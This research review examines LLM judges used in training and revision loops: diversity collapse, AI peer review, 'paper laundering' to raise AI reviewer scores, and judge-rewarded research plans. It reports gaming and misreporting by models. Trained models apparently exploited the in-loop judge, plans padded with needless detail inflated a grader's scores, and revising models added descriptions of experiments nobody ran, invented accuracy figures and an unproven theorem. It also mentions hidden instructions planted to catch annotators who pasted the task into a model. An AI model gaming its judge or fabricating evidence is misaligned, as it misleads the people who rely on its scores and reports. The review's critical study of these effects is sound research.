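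The judge in the loop was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. The held-out judge was GPT-5.2, which the researchers had first checked against human labels for 80 pairs of solutions. It matched 85% of the labels, including 62 of the 64 on which both annotators had agreed but only 6 of the 16 on which they had disagreed. GPT-5.2 is therefore much more reliable on clear differences than on subtle ones.

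The table shows accuracy on olympiad problems and the average number of approaches that each judge found in 16 correct solutions.

| Training | Accuracy, one attempt | At least one of 32 attempts correct | Approaches, Qwen (in the loop) | Approaches, GPT-5.2 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| Correctness only | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Plus square-root bonus | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.657 | 1.426 |
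| Plus smoothed bonus | 29.4% | 64.3% | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| Plus linear bonus | 29.5% | 66.2% | 1.708 | 1.492 |

The bonus did not increase variety. After training with the bonus, both judges found fewer approaches than before training, and GPT-5.2 also found fewer than after training for correctness alone. Qwen's counts, which the bonus was meant to reward, were about the same with the bonus as without it. The bonus did not reduce accuracy.

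### Crossed verdicts

Qwen found fewer approaches than GPT-5.2 in the first two rows and more in the last three. With the square-root bonus, Qwen's count fell by 18% during training and GPT-5.2's by 38%, and Qwen's count became the higher of the two within the first few steps.

Qwen did not find more approaches than GPT-5.2 in every row, as it would have if it simply drew finer distinctions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the judge used in training classified as different.

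That explanation is plausible, but the crossing is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 score some of the models, though not the ones trained with the judge's bonus. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Claude in the untrained model (2.302 against 2.129) and fewer in one trained with the bonus for varied wording (1.519 against 1.756). Neither judge had influenced that training, yet their scores crossed by almost as much as those of GPT-5.2 and Qwen. Judges' scores may simply differ more on some kinds of narrow output.

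Claude's verdicts on the bonus-trained models would help settle the question. If they matched GPT-5.2's, the extra approaches would probably be an artifact of Qwen's judging. If they matched Qwen's, GPT-5.2 would be the outlier.

The wording bonus used no judge, and GPT-5.2 found almost as little variety after it (1.519) as after the judge's bonus. Part of the loss of variety may therefore come from adding any bonus of this kind.

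### Artificial Hivemind

Models also give similar answers to questions that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times. The researchers measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, with 1 as the maximum similarity.

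When a single model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

These figures need a baseline because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. For reference, Jiang and colleagues give a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs from the whole pool. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues used a stricter baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), comparing answers to the same request that express different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2%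 of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times that share, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared.

The similarity figures also can't show whether models are less varied than people, because there is no human baseline. Models asked for a metaphor about time compared it to a river in 90% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

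*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) roughly compares models with people without relying on embeddings. In tests that ended in October, 105 models gave one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree". Oak made up 95% of the models' tree answers, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an older survey of US students. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer accounted for 69% of model answers and 36% of human ones. The tasks differed, since the students were listing as many examples as they could.

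### Do judges prefer the commonest answer?

If judges preferred the most common answers, feedback loops that use them would make outputs more alike. The experiment in *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, did not test for this preference, although Parikh writes that they showed that judges and reward models "prefer the modal outputs".

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs. They compared the average human verdicts with scores from four LLM judges, six reward models and 56 language models, using perplexity as the language models' score. The scores tracked human ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally and among answers on which people disagreed. The researchers did not test whether a judge's score rises with how common an answer is.

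We should expect a judge to predict human ratings somewhat less well when answers are similar, as happened with the best-of-16 judge once revision had removed the worst faults. Much of the remaining difference between the answers' average human ratings is also due to chance, which even a good judge can't predict.

The finding still matters for a loop, because a judge that gives different scores to equally good answers will favour some of them for reasons that people don't share. If those reasons are consistent, outputs will drift towards the answers it scores highest, whether those are common or rare.

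Jiang and colleagues' data could help distinguish these cases. A researcher could take answers that people rated equally, count how often models produce each idea, and check whether the judges' scores rise with that count.

### Shared data and supervised fine-tuning

Models could also give similar answers because they learned from similar text. Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data sources and training on other models' output as possible causes, but did not test either. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one recurring pattern in an open model's fiction, stories about lighthouses and characters called Elias, to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

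In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a model family with public training data, through each stage of training. The first stage after basic training is usually *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference-pair training and reinforcement learning come next.

The reasoning version of Olmo 3, which imitated two other models, lost 62% of its variety of meaning during fine-tuning, averaged over 15 tasks. Preference training removed only another 4%. The ordinary chat version, which learned from more sources, lost 38% during fine-tuning and another 23% during preference training. Both versions kept only about a third of the original variety. Models that skipped both of these stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

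A GPT model judged some of the chat version's preference pairs, but Karouzos and colleagues' comparison can't show how much of the 23% is due to that judge. The two versions also differed in their other data, and the reasoning version had little variety left to lose by that stage.

Some of the lost variety came from mistakes. On one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the drop remained when the researchers considered only correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. The reasoning version's stories became more varied in wording, with the score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but less varied in meaning, with the score falling from 0.54 to 0.20. An LLM judge preferred these stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, though a judge that favors conventional stories might have done so anyway.

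Parikh also found the largest change at supervised fine-tuning. Before it, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model gave the answer most common among the 105 models 23% of the time. Afterwards it did so 54% of the time, though part of that increase comes from learning to answer the question at all. Later stages added only three or four percentage points.

Studies differ on which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu that found variety remained intact after supervised fine-tuning but fell during preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can be less or more varied than the data they imitate, depending on the model and dataset.

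### Convergence already present in base models

Supervised fine-tuning may mostly bring out preferences that a model already has. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned only to continue text, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of these concerned the five test topics or used the comparisons that later emerged. The model still settled on a favourite comparison for four of the topics, such as a river for time.

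The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic. When it used the model's existing favourite comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, versus 1% to 12% when it used the sixth most common. Comparisons to food, such as "Time is a sandwich", never became established.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time after seeing it five to seven times. Commercial fine-tuning uses far more data and could easily repeat a pattern that often.

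They also tested base models, without fine-tuning. Llama's metaphors for time were varied when it simply completed a sentence, but when the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of them compared time to a river. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. These base models were trained without a judge. However, the training data of recent base models probably includes a good deal of chatbot text, and a prompt that sounds like a chatbot may bring out habits from that text. Judges may have helped shape the chatbots that wrote it, so sameness in a base model doesn't completely rule out an earlier judge's influence.

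Parikh found a similar pattern with one-word answers. When given a short list of the models' most popular answers in each category, the Olmo base model already ranked the overall favourite first in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. The favourite was also the most frequent word in written text in only 14 of 96 categories, so word frequency alone does not explain the preference.

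Later training still affects how strongly a model converges. DeepSeek's v3.2 and v3-0324 models share an original base, but v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in 7.

### Human raters and the typical answer

People may also teach models to be predictable. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that human raters have a *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar text. They found that among 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, the more predictable answer tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. This held for both base models they used to measure predictability.

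They describe a rater's reward as the answer's true value plus a bonus for typicality:

reward = true value + α × log p

Here p is the probability that the base model gives the answer, α is the strength of the bias, and β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the base model. Among answers of equal value, the ideal trained model gives each one a probability proportional to p^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

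For example, γ is 3 if α is twice β. If the base model was twice as likely to tell one joke as another equally good one, the first joke then becomes 2³, or 8, times as likely as the second. A weak preference can therefore have a large effect when many answers are equally good.

The evidence for the bias doesn't rule out the possibility that raters are rewarding clarity rather than familiarity. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also tend to be more predictable.

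The formula also applies to an LLM judge. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the open judges they tested favoured predictable text more strongly than people did. Replacing human raters with such a judge would raise α, which should make the trained model's answers more alike. This is the best reason to suspect that judges add to sameness, but it is a prediction drawn from two separate findings.

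Prompting can recover some of the lost variety without retraining. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for several answers along with the probability of each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts asking for originality also spread the embeddings out, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. In both cases, a developer could lose the variety again by having a judge pick the best answer.

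### Changing only the judge

To show that a judge causes sameness, a researcher would have to train the same starting model on the same data and prompts several times, changing only the judge. The number of candidates, length of training and penalty for moving away from the base model would also stay fixed. If the model's outputs become more alike with one judge than with another, or converge on different kinds of response, the judge is responsible for that difference.

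Any sameness that appears under every judge is harder to explain. It could come from the generator, the data, the training method or a preference that all the judges share. Another run with the judge's scores shuffled among the candidates would help separate these causes. The shuffled scores would have the same spread but would no longer reflect the judge's preferences, so any narrowing in that run would have to come from something else.

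Some existing experiments come close. Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical models with a weak judge and a strong one, changing nothing else, but they compared the quality of the answers, not how similar they were to each other. Lee and colleagues measured variety but used only one judge in the loop. Repeating their experiment with GPT-5.2 in the loop and Qwen held out would directly test whether the model adapts to whichever judge is in the loop. If it does, GPT-5.2's count of approaches should remain higher than Qwen's after training. If GPT-5.2's count fell below Qwen's again, the original crossing would probably reflect a difference between the two judges rather than adaptation.

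## Papers revised to satisfy AI reviewers

Researchers have long submitted papers to conferences and journals, revised them in response to reviewers' scores and criticism, and often submitted them again. Language models now both review papers and help revise them. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. Detection software classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. An author who expects an AI reviewer can ask a similar model for a review before submitting and revise the paper until its score rises.

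### How well reviewers agree

Human reviewers, whose reviews are the obvious reference measure for such a loop, disagree a great deal. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between two reviewers' scores for the same ICLR paper. In 2021 NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers independently. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, report that the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first accepted and accepted roughly 15% of those the first rejected. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers overall, which is lower than half because both committees rejected most submissions.

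Some of this disagreement comes from reviewers using the scale differently. An analysis of a similar NeurIPS experiment from 2014 found a correlation of 0.55 after adjusting for that.

Hatzel and colleagues compared six AI reviewers with human ones on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to language-technology conferences. About a third were rejected papers, which earlier studies of this venue had mostly lacked. Human scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.26. The best model, Qwen3.6-35B, reached 0.28 averaged over five prompts, but the researchers compared each AI score with whichever human score was closest, which makes the AI reviewers look better than they would against a randomly chosen human. If two people gave a paper 2 and 4 and the model gave it 3.5, only the 4 counted.

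On the five-point scale, the best combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points, only slightly better than the 0.68 from guessing 2.5 for every paper. Human reviewers missed it by 0.25, but each reviewer's own score probably counted towards the average, and many papers had only one review.

AI scores also predict acceptance less well than human scores do. Among 8,015 ICLR papers with both kinds of review, Baumann and colleagues found that an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. The comparison is partly circular, because the people who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have trusted the human ones more.

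A single human review is too noisy to show whether a revision improved a paper. Much of that noise would average out across hundreds of papers, so human ratings could still show whether a revision loop works.

### Ten rounds with one model

Hatzel and colleagues then tested whether authors could raise AI scores by editing the text. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, reviewed a paper, then read its own review, chose one weakness to address, picked one type of edit from a permitted list and proposed new wording. In a separate call, the model checked that the edit was of a permitted type and that the passage it replaced appeared in the paper. If the edit failed, the paper stayed as it was for that round. The model then reviewed the new version, and the cycle ran ten times.

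The experiment had three settings. The cosmetic setting, labelled "constrained" in the paper, allowed only superficial changes, such as clarifying a sentence, moving material around, using stronger adjectives or phrasing claims more confidently. The default setting allowed the same changes but used a different prompt. The adversarial setting added dishonest edits, including invented experiments, falsely improved numbers and fabricated citations.

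As a control, the researchers had the model review the unedited papers again ten times. The table compares each paper's last score with its first. The effect size is a standardised measure of the average change, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small.

| Setting | Score rose | No change | Score fell | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% | −0.03 |
| Cosmetic | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% | 0.20 |
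| Default | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% | 0.10 |

The paper's abstract reports that scores rose for 36% of papers, which is the result for the cosmetic setting. But scores also rose for 27% of unedited papers, because Qwen often gives the same paper a different score when it reviews it again. When it reviewed each paper three times with the prompt used in the loop, the three scores differed for 79% of papers. Compared with no editing, cosmetic editing increased the share of papers with a higher score by about 9 percentage points and reduced the share with a lower score by about 6.

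Only the cosmetic setting produced a statistically significant rise across all papers under the researchers' strict threshold. The effect was larger for papers that human reviewers had rejected (0.32) than for accepted ones (0.13).

The appendix makes it hard to tell why the cosmetic setting did better than the default one. In the main text, the default prompt is described as based on earlier work by Baumann and colleagues, but in the appendix the prompt labelled "constrained" closely follows their wording, while the one labelled "default" specifies "minor, non-functional edits". The labels may have been swapped. Both prompts also forbid new experiments and changes of meaning, so the settings are more alike than their names suggest.

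Allowing the model to cheat in the adversarial setting helped surprisingly little. The model almost always chose to add descriptions of new experiments or comparisons, whether or not anyone had run them. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions contradicted the rest of the paper and that the contradictions were penalised in the next review. They also suggest that safety training discouraged the model from inventing evidence, but describing an experiment nobody ran is already inventing evidence. The adversarial percentages are consistent with a set of 660 papers rather than 984, so this setting may not be directly comparable with the others.

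One model, Qwen, wrote the reviews, made the edits, checked them and gave the final scores. The researchers did not show the edited papers to another AI reviewer or to people, so the higher scores could reflect clearer papers or wording that only Qwen scores highly.

### Paper laundering

In May 2026, Baumann and colleagues tried a simpler approach they call *paper laundering*. They gave a model the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a complete rewrite that would earn 10 out of 10. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

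| | Hatzel and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 984 from ACL Rolling Review | 60 from ICLR 2026 |
| Revision | Ten rounds, one edit at a time | One rewrite of the whole paper |
| Editor | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 |
| AI reviewer | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Second review of unedited papers | Yes | No |
| Main result | Scores rose for 36%, against 27% without edits | Average rise of 0.45 on a ten-point scale |

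The average rise of 0.45 covers 24 combinations of prompt, editor and reviewer, nearly all of which showed a significant increase. The lack of an unedited control matters less for this average than it would for a count of papers whose scores rose, because the researchers chose the papers at random and chance changes in the scores should roughly cancel out.

Laundering probably worked better than the ten-round loop partly because it allowed much larger changes. The editor's instructions were to resolve every weakness, add missing content and deepen the analysis of the experiments without running new ones. Baumann and colleagues read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures and another a new theorem without a proof. Hatzel and colleagues object that a prompt like this doesn't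 restrict the editor to cosmetic changes. The experiment shows that a rewrite without new research can raise the score, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from style.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) reports an experiment that isolated one feature of style, confidence. The researchers rewrote 504 ICLR papers in more and less confident language. Five of the six AI reviewers gave the confident versions higher scores, both for papers that people had accepted and for those they had rejected. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so only for the accepted papers.

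Laundering increased both emphasis and hedging. On average, it added 34 emphatic words such as "robust" to each paper and removed 23, and it added 52 hedging words such as "may" and removed 29. The hedging may have come from the prompt, which asked for claims of appropriate scope. If AI reviewers prefer confidence, the added hedges probably did not cause the higher scores, and some of them may have made the papers more accurate.

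GPT reviewers' scores tended to rise more than Claude's, which Baumann and colleagues describe as consistent with self-preference. But GPT models did all the rewriting, so GPT reviewers may instead be easier to influence whichever model rewrites the paper. Having Claude rewrite the same papers would help separate the two explanations.

### Did the papers get better?

Neither study had people rate the revised papers, but Zhao and colleagues did in March 2026. Their system searched for a rubric that predicts a paper's citation count, then repeatedly revised papers to score well on that rubric, under instructions not to alter the experimental results. In blind comparisons, human experts preferred the revised version 79% of the time. Editing a paper for an AI reviewer can therefore improve it for human readers too, at least in presentation, but the experts' preference doesn't show that the revised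 papers' claims were better supported.

A check of individual criticisms gives a less favourable picture. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVAL*, had a model revise papers in response to AI reviews, then had AI reviewers read the new versions. For 22 papers, they collected the criticisms that were missing from the second set of reviews. Two annotators examined the 174 that an author could have fixed by editing the text, and found that the revision had addressed 81 of them. For the other 93, the problem remained. Some of these criticisms would probably have disappeared even without a revision, since a model seldom writes the same review twice. A shorter list of criticisms is therefore not reliable evidence that a paper has improved.

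Scores rose in that experiment too, by about 0.3 points for the human-written papers. However, Li and colleagues revised only papers that every reviewer had scored below 6. Papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when reviewed again, even without changes, and the experiment had no control group of unrevised papers.

A revision loop can also do new research. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (September 2026) gave an agent 30 ICLR papers and their code. Of the papers, 25 had been rejected and five were borderline. Over five rounds, the agent ran experiments, added comparisons and rewrote the text. Human reviews guided the first round, and an AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions guided the rest. The papers gained 1.16 points on that reviewer's scores and 0.65 on those of Stanford Reviewer, a held-out judge. The two may use the scale differently, but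 the held-out gain suggests that a good part of the improvement was not specific to the reviewer in the loop.

The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea. The second figure is low partly because the agent had instructions not to change a paper's central contribution.

Papers improved less when the agent worked from a fixed prompt instead of reviews. Vats and colleagues conclude that the reviews helped, but the only reviewer that scored both groups was the one used in the loop. Papers revised on a reviewer's advice should score better with that reviewer even if the advice is poor. Scoring the fixed-prompt papers with Stanford Reviewer as well would be a fairer test.

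### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

If AI reviewers prefer AI-written papers, researchers have a reason to let a model write for them, even without a revision loop. Li and colleagues tested for this preference with 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics. For each paper, a research agent built on two DeepSeek models wrote another from the same keywords. The agent predicted its results instead of running experiments, and its claimed improvements could not exceed those in the matching human paper.

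In the current version of the study, GPT-5.5 scored the AI-written papers an average of 0.33 points higher on a ten-point scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.17 points higher, and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored them 0.14 points higher.

The researchers then took the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had favoured the AI-written paper most. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They chose the human paper in 17 judgments (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), and called the rest ties. That difference is small enough to be chance. The selection is a bigger problem, because an AI reviewer is most likely to have made a mistake in the pairs with the largest gaps. Human judges would tend to disagree with it there even if it had no bias. The result also doesn't show which papers people would prefer in the other 85 pairs.

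By contrast, *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform for human and AI researchers, reports that AI reviewers gave AI-generated submissions lower scores than human-written ones, among both accepted and rejected papers. The two groups were not matched by topic or quality, so the AI-generated papers may simply have been worse.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for favouritism in real peer review, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text came from a language model, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the share exceeded 15%. A person was normally still responsible for an AI-assisted review. These are the average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

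| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave both groups higher scores than human reviews did, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Human reviewers rated those papers almost a full point lower than the others (first column), so the two groups differ in quality as well as authorship. The difference in quality, rather than favouritism, may explain the larger increase.

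Suppose, as an extreme case, that a reviewer gives every paper 6.5 without reading it. That is 1.38 points above the human score for human-written papers and 2.35 points above it for AI-assisted ones. The reviewer seems to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.97 points, although it treats all papers identically. Any reviewer that is lenient towards weak papers will produce a milder version of the same pattern.

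Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient than human ones toward weak papers. They used one human review of each paper to estimate its quality, then compared the scores in the remaining reviews. Among papers rated 3 or below, AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. The gap disappeared as quality rose. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of this group but only 2.2% of papers rated 8 or above.

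Comparing reviews of the same paper removes some of the confounding. Among 10,945 papers that received both kinds of review, the apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to a statistically insignificant 0.096. The remaining difference may reflect leniency towards weaker papers in general, since the AI-assisted papers in this group could still be weaker. Among accepted papers, the researchers found no significant favouritism.

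The evidence doesn't rule out a small preference. When the researchers compared different papers of similar estimated quality, AI-assisted reviews seemed to favour AI-assisted papers of middling quality by about half a point, but this effect did not appear when they compared reviews of the same paper. A single human score is also a poor measure of quality, so the groups of papers may still have differed in quality. Most of the apparent favouritism disappeared once the researchers accounted for a judge that is bad at recognising weak work, as with the controls for self-preference in laboratory tests.

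Fully automated reviews were even more lenient. GPT-4o, an old model, gave almost every ICLR 2025 paper between 6 and 7 regardless of quality, much like the imaginary reviewer above. It appeared to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.63 points overall, but not among accepted papers. Newer AI reviewers are often generous too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that the AI reviewers it tested gave higher ratings than people did. Baumann and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 6.1, to papers that people had scored 4.3.

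If AI reviewers are lenient but don't favour model-written papers, authors gain nothing by having a model write the paper. A weak paper still has a better chance of acceptance than it should.

### Did revised papers become more alike?

Only one of these studies, by Baumann and colleagues, measured whether revised papers became more alike. The average similarity between embeddings of the papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after laundering. However, the researchers report 6,903 comparisons, while 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs. It takes 118 documents to form 6,903 pairs, so some papers may appear in more than one version, which would affect the averages.

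Even if the increase is real, it doesn't show that the papers converged on the judge's preferences, because nobody rated the laundered papers. As with the revised essays, some of the similarity could also come from the rewriting itself, and the experiment had no control in which a model rewrote the papers without an AI review.

Li and colleagues ran an experiment close to the missing control, in which a model polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content. When the model had polished 40% of the text, the average AI score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94, and several features of the writing had moved towards those of AI-written papers. Rewriting by a model therefore seems enough to shift the style and raise the score, without a loop that optimizes the score. The researchers did not measure whether the polished papers became more similar to each other.

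The reviews themselves could also make papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers averaged 0.65 in similarity, against 0.47 for human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of papers. Authors who are asked the same question may add similar paragraphs to their papers. Part of the similarity comes from using one prompt with a fixed format, since among the reviews that ICLR papers actually received, the AI-generated ones were only slightly more alike than the others (0.486 against 0.467).

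AI reviewers may also affect which subjects researchers choose. Li and colleagues matched papers about the failures and risks of AI models with papers proposing new methods that had received the same human score. All three AI reviewers scored the papers about failures and risks lower, by 0.31 to 0.48 points. Among those that had scored poorly from the start, GPT-5.5's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.75 after five revisions. A conference that used AI scores to decide which papers to accept would publish fewer papers about failures and risks, even if no authors revised their work.

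## Research plans: approval before execution

Unlike a finished paper, a research plan has no results, so the judge has to guess whether it would work, and features such as detail or ambition can easily influence the guess. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write plans using a judge's scores as the reward. Human experts then preferred the trained model's plans, so judge-driven training may really have improved the output in this case.

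### Criteria taken from published papers

A published paper describes a problem and a way of solving it, so it can supply both a task and a marking scheme. Llama 4 Maverick extracted up to three insights from each paper. For each insight, it wrote a research goal describing the situation the researchers had faced, 15 criteria for a good plan, and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each list of criteria to ten and chose the best set of goal, criteria and solution from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, plus separate collections for medicine and for recent preprints in eight quantitative fields.

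One goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of its criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation, and others add requirements it doesn't state, such as a rule for when to stop editing.

Qwen3-30B generated the plans, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them. Only the grader saw the criteria and the reference solution. For each criterion, the grader listed which of seven general guidelines the plan broke, for example by being vague, overlooking a flaw or requiring unnecessary effort. A criterion counted as met only if the list was empty. The reward was the share of criteria met, as in the medical experiments, minus a full point if the plan ran over 750 words.

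Goel and colleagues added the word limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments. They also had the grader list a plan's weaknesses before marking it, because models small enough to run locally were otherwise too lenient.

### Stopping before the graders diverged

During training, Claude Sonnet 4 scored plans for a separate set of goals. Its scores rose along with Qwen's until about step 120, then stopped tracking them as Qwen's kept rising. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the Qwen grader's scores. The researchers therefore used the model from step 100.

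Stopping early did not solve every problem. The scores Qwen gave for cost and effort rose during training while Claude's fell, so the Qwen grader was evidently poor at recognising needless complexity.

Claude was not fully held out, since it helped select the training data and chose the stopping point. The human experts are a better reference measure because the researchers consulted them only after they finished developing the model.

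### What the experts preferred

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison. One annotator had used a language model in a pilot, so the researchers banned language models and hid instructions in the guidelines to expose anyone who pasted the task into a model.

| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
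|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| More thorough investigation | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average overall rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts preferred the trained model overall but showed little agreement about which of its plans were better. All three agreed on 33 goals, and the trained model won 31 of them. If each expert had independently favoured the trained model 70% of the time, they would have agreed on about 37 goals, and it would have won 34 of them.

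The training therefore produced plans that experts approve of more, which is stronger evidence of improvement than a rising judge score. It also made the plans more complicated, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the Qwen grader's weakness at judging cost and effort. The judge's bias seems to have carried over into the plans.

The evidence outside machine learning is weaker because only language models judged those plans. With Claude as the grader, training on medical goals raised the share of criteria met from 38.8% to 43.5%. But when Claude had to choose the better plan, it chose the trained model's in only 28.5% of comparisons, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 60.7% and 69.1%. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal when their judges no longer had the rubric. Claude may be the wrong judge to trust here, since it had agreed with the experts' majority view on only half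 of the machine learning goals.

A plan can also score well on these rubrics because it is written out in full. In tests with a smaller model, the trained model's plans met 29.7% of the criteria, while the reference solutions met 24.1%. The reference solutions summarise research that worked well enough to be published, but Llama, which wrote the summaries, left out many details.

Some of the criteria were also too easy to guess. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model check whether each criterion could be inferred from the research goal alone, and found that 31% of the machine learning criteria could. They warn that a model could raise its reward by paraphrasing the goal. The guidelines Goel and colleagues used should prevent the crudest version of this, because a plan has to explain how it will meet a requirement. Still, the experts saw the largest improvement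 in meeting stated requirements, which is also the easiest part of a plan to check by reading.

Wang and colleagues reduced the share of guessable criteria to 3.7% by drawing the goal and the criteria from different parts of each paper. Their evidence that this produces better plans again comes from LLM judges. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the criteria, checked them for overlap and scored the plans on the benchmarks.

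### When researchers carried out the ideas

Nobody carried out the plans in these experiments, so the experts could only forecast the outcomes. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how accurate such forecasts are by randomly assigning 43 researchers to carry out ideas about prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. The researchers could change experimental details but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it.

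Experts had already scored the ideas in an earlier study. A similar pool of 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects, without knowing where the ideas came from. All the reviewers were people. These are the average scores out of 10:

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
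| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four qualities, but their scores fell significantly more on each one after execution. They finished below the human ideas, though with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance.

Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. Afterwards they could see the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs that few had mentioned before. Some AI ideas had scored higher because they promised too much. Six proposed evaluations by human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. One of these ideas had received a high excitement score largely because it planned a study with native speakers. Leaving out these six ideas did not change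 the conclusion.

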